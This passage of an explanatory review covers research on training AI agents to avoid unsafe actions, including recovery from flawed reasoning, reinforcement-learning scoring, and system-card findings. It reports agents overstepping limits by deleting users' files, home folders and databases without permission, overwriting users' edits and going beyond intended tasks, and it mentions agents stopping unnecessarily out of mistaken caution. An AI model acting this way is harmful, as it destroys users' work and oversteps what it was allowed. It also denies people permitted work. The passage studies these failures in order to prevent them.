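In a comparison of individual runs, 50 of 151 previously safe runs became unsafe with the instructions, while 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent did something unsafe but didn't complete the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them. Refining the instructions using feedback from harmless tasks made the agents more capable but less safe. Instructions written by experts had a similar effect, so the problem isn't specific to instructions drawn from recorded runs.

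These experiments are about people asking for something harmful. There is much less evidence about accidents, such as an agent wiping a customer's database while tidying up files, which are closer to the case of the careful driver whose recordings never show the cliff edge. Neither the early experience experiments nor the terminal study counted such accidents, and Hahm and colleagues did not test whether adding failed runs to the demonstrations would prevent them.

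### Starting from a mistake and correcting it

Some safety training gives the model a harmful or mistaken partial answer and teaches it to recover. These recovery examples are similar to those DAgger collects.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, found that models that write out their reasoning before answering tend to continue in an unsafe direction if their reasoning starts that way. When they made several models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, the share of safe answers fell by about a third on average. Starting from a safer model's reasoning raised the share.

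During training, RECAP gives the model the beginning of an argument along with some requests. For harmful requests, the argument favors complying, and for harmless ones it favors refusing. The model has to finish the reasoning and answer. Its reward depends on the final answer, so following the opening argument would usually earn a low reward.

The training adjusts only what the model writes after the supplied opening, so that the model doesn't learn to produce the bad reasoning itself.

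Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, RECAP improved safety scores by about 12 per cent on openly harmful requests and 21 per cent on requests that disguised the harm. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. The improvement also appeared in normal use, where nobody supplies a bad start. But the tests measured written answers, so they don't show whether an agent would notice halfway through a task that it was about to delete the wrong files.

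Researchers have used the same idea in supervised training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) looks for the partial answer most likely to lead to a harmful continuation and trains the model to refuse from there. *AgentBoundary* (2026) applies corrections to agents that use tools, training a model to make the smallest possible changes to the agent's unsafe thoughts and leave its safe ones unchanged. The model also corrects thoughts that would make the agent stop unnecessarily, such as the mistaken belief that test data is sensitive.

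Corrections may also be better than filtering. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studied models that learned from some harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and then behaved badly on unrelated questions. Replacing a quarter of the harmful examples with corrected versions reduced this bad behavior more than deleting the same examples did. Deleting an example removes a bad answer but doesn't show the model a good one. This result is also about answers to questions, so it's only indirect evidence about agents.

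### Failures that come from practice

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts at each task. The agent's bad attempts serve as negative examples, so developers don't need to record experts failing.

Demonstrations still help when used before reinforcement learning. In the early experience experiments, a model that had seen no demonstrations did worst after reinforcement learning. Models trained with early experience did best, and they stayed ahead of the imitation-only models in all three environments tested.

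As in the driving work of Luo and colleagues, the training often compares several attempts at the same task. The version that Peng and colleagues used calculates, for each attempt,

advantage = (score − average score)/standard deviation of the scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If three attempts score 1 and one scores 0, their advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73. If all four get the same score, this version discards the task.

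An agent can therefore learn to avoid a failure only if the failure happens during training and lowers the score. Suppose an agent deletes a file it shouldn't in one attempt out of 1,000. A group of eight attempts has a 0.8 per cent chance of including such a deletion. If the grader checks only whether the finished program works, an attempt that deletes the file can still score 1. Training makes the deletion more likely whenever another attempt in the group fails that check.

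Developers can address unsafe behavior by recreating the situations that provoke it during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

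OpenAI also trained a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to avoid overwriting users' work. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. Earlier models had relied on extra instructions to be cautious, and OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 to do without them. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though this remained rare.

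Soon after GPT-5.6 was released, several developers reported that it had deleted important files and databases without permission (OECD incident entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that in most of the cases OpenAI had investigated, the agent was running with full access and no sandbox. It tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

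This mistake differs from overwriting a user's edits, so an agent could learn to avoid one and still make the other. The reports are consistent with a gap in the training but don't prove one, because people outside OpenAI don't know which failures the model encountered during training. The reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many similar tasks went well.

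OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the next major model, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI had changed both how it graded behaviour during reinforcement learning and the data used in the first stage of training, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from penalising failures.
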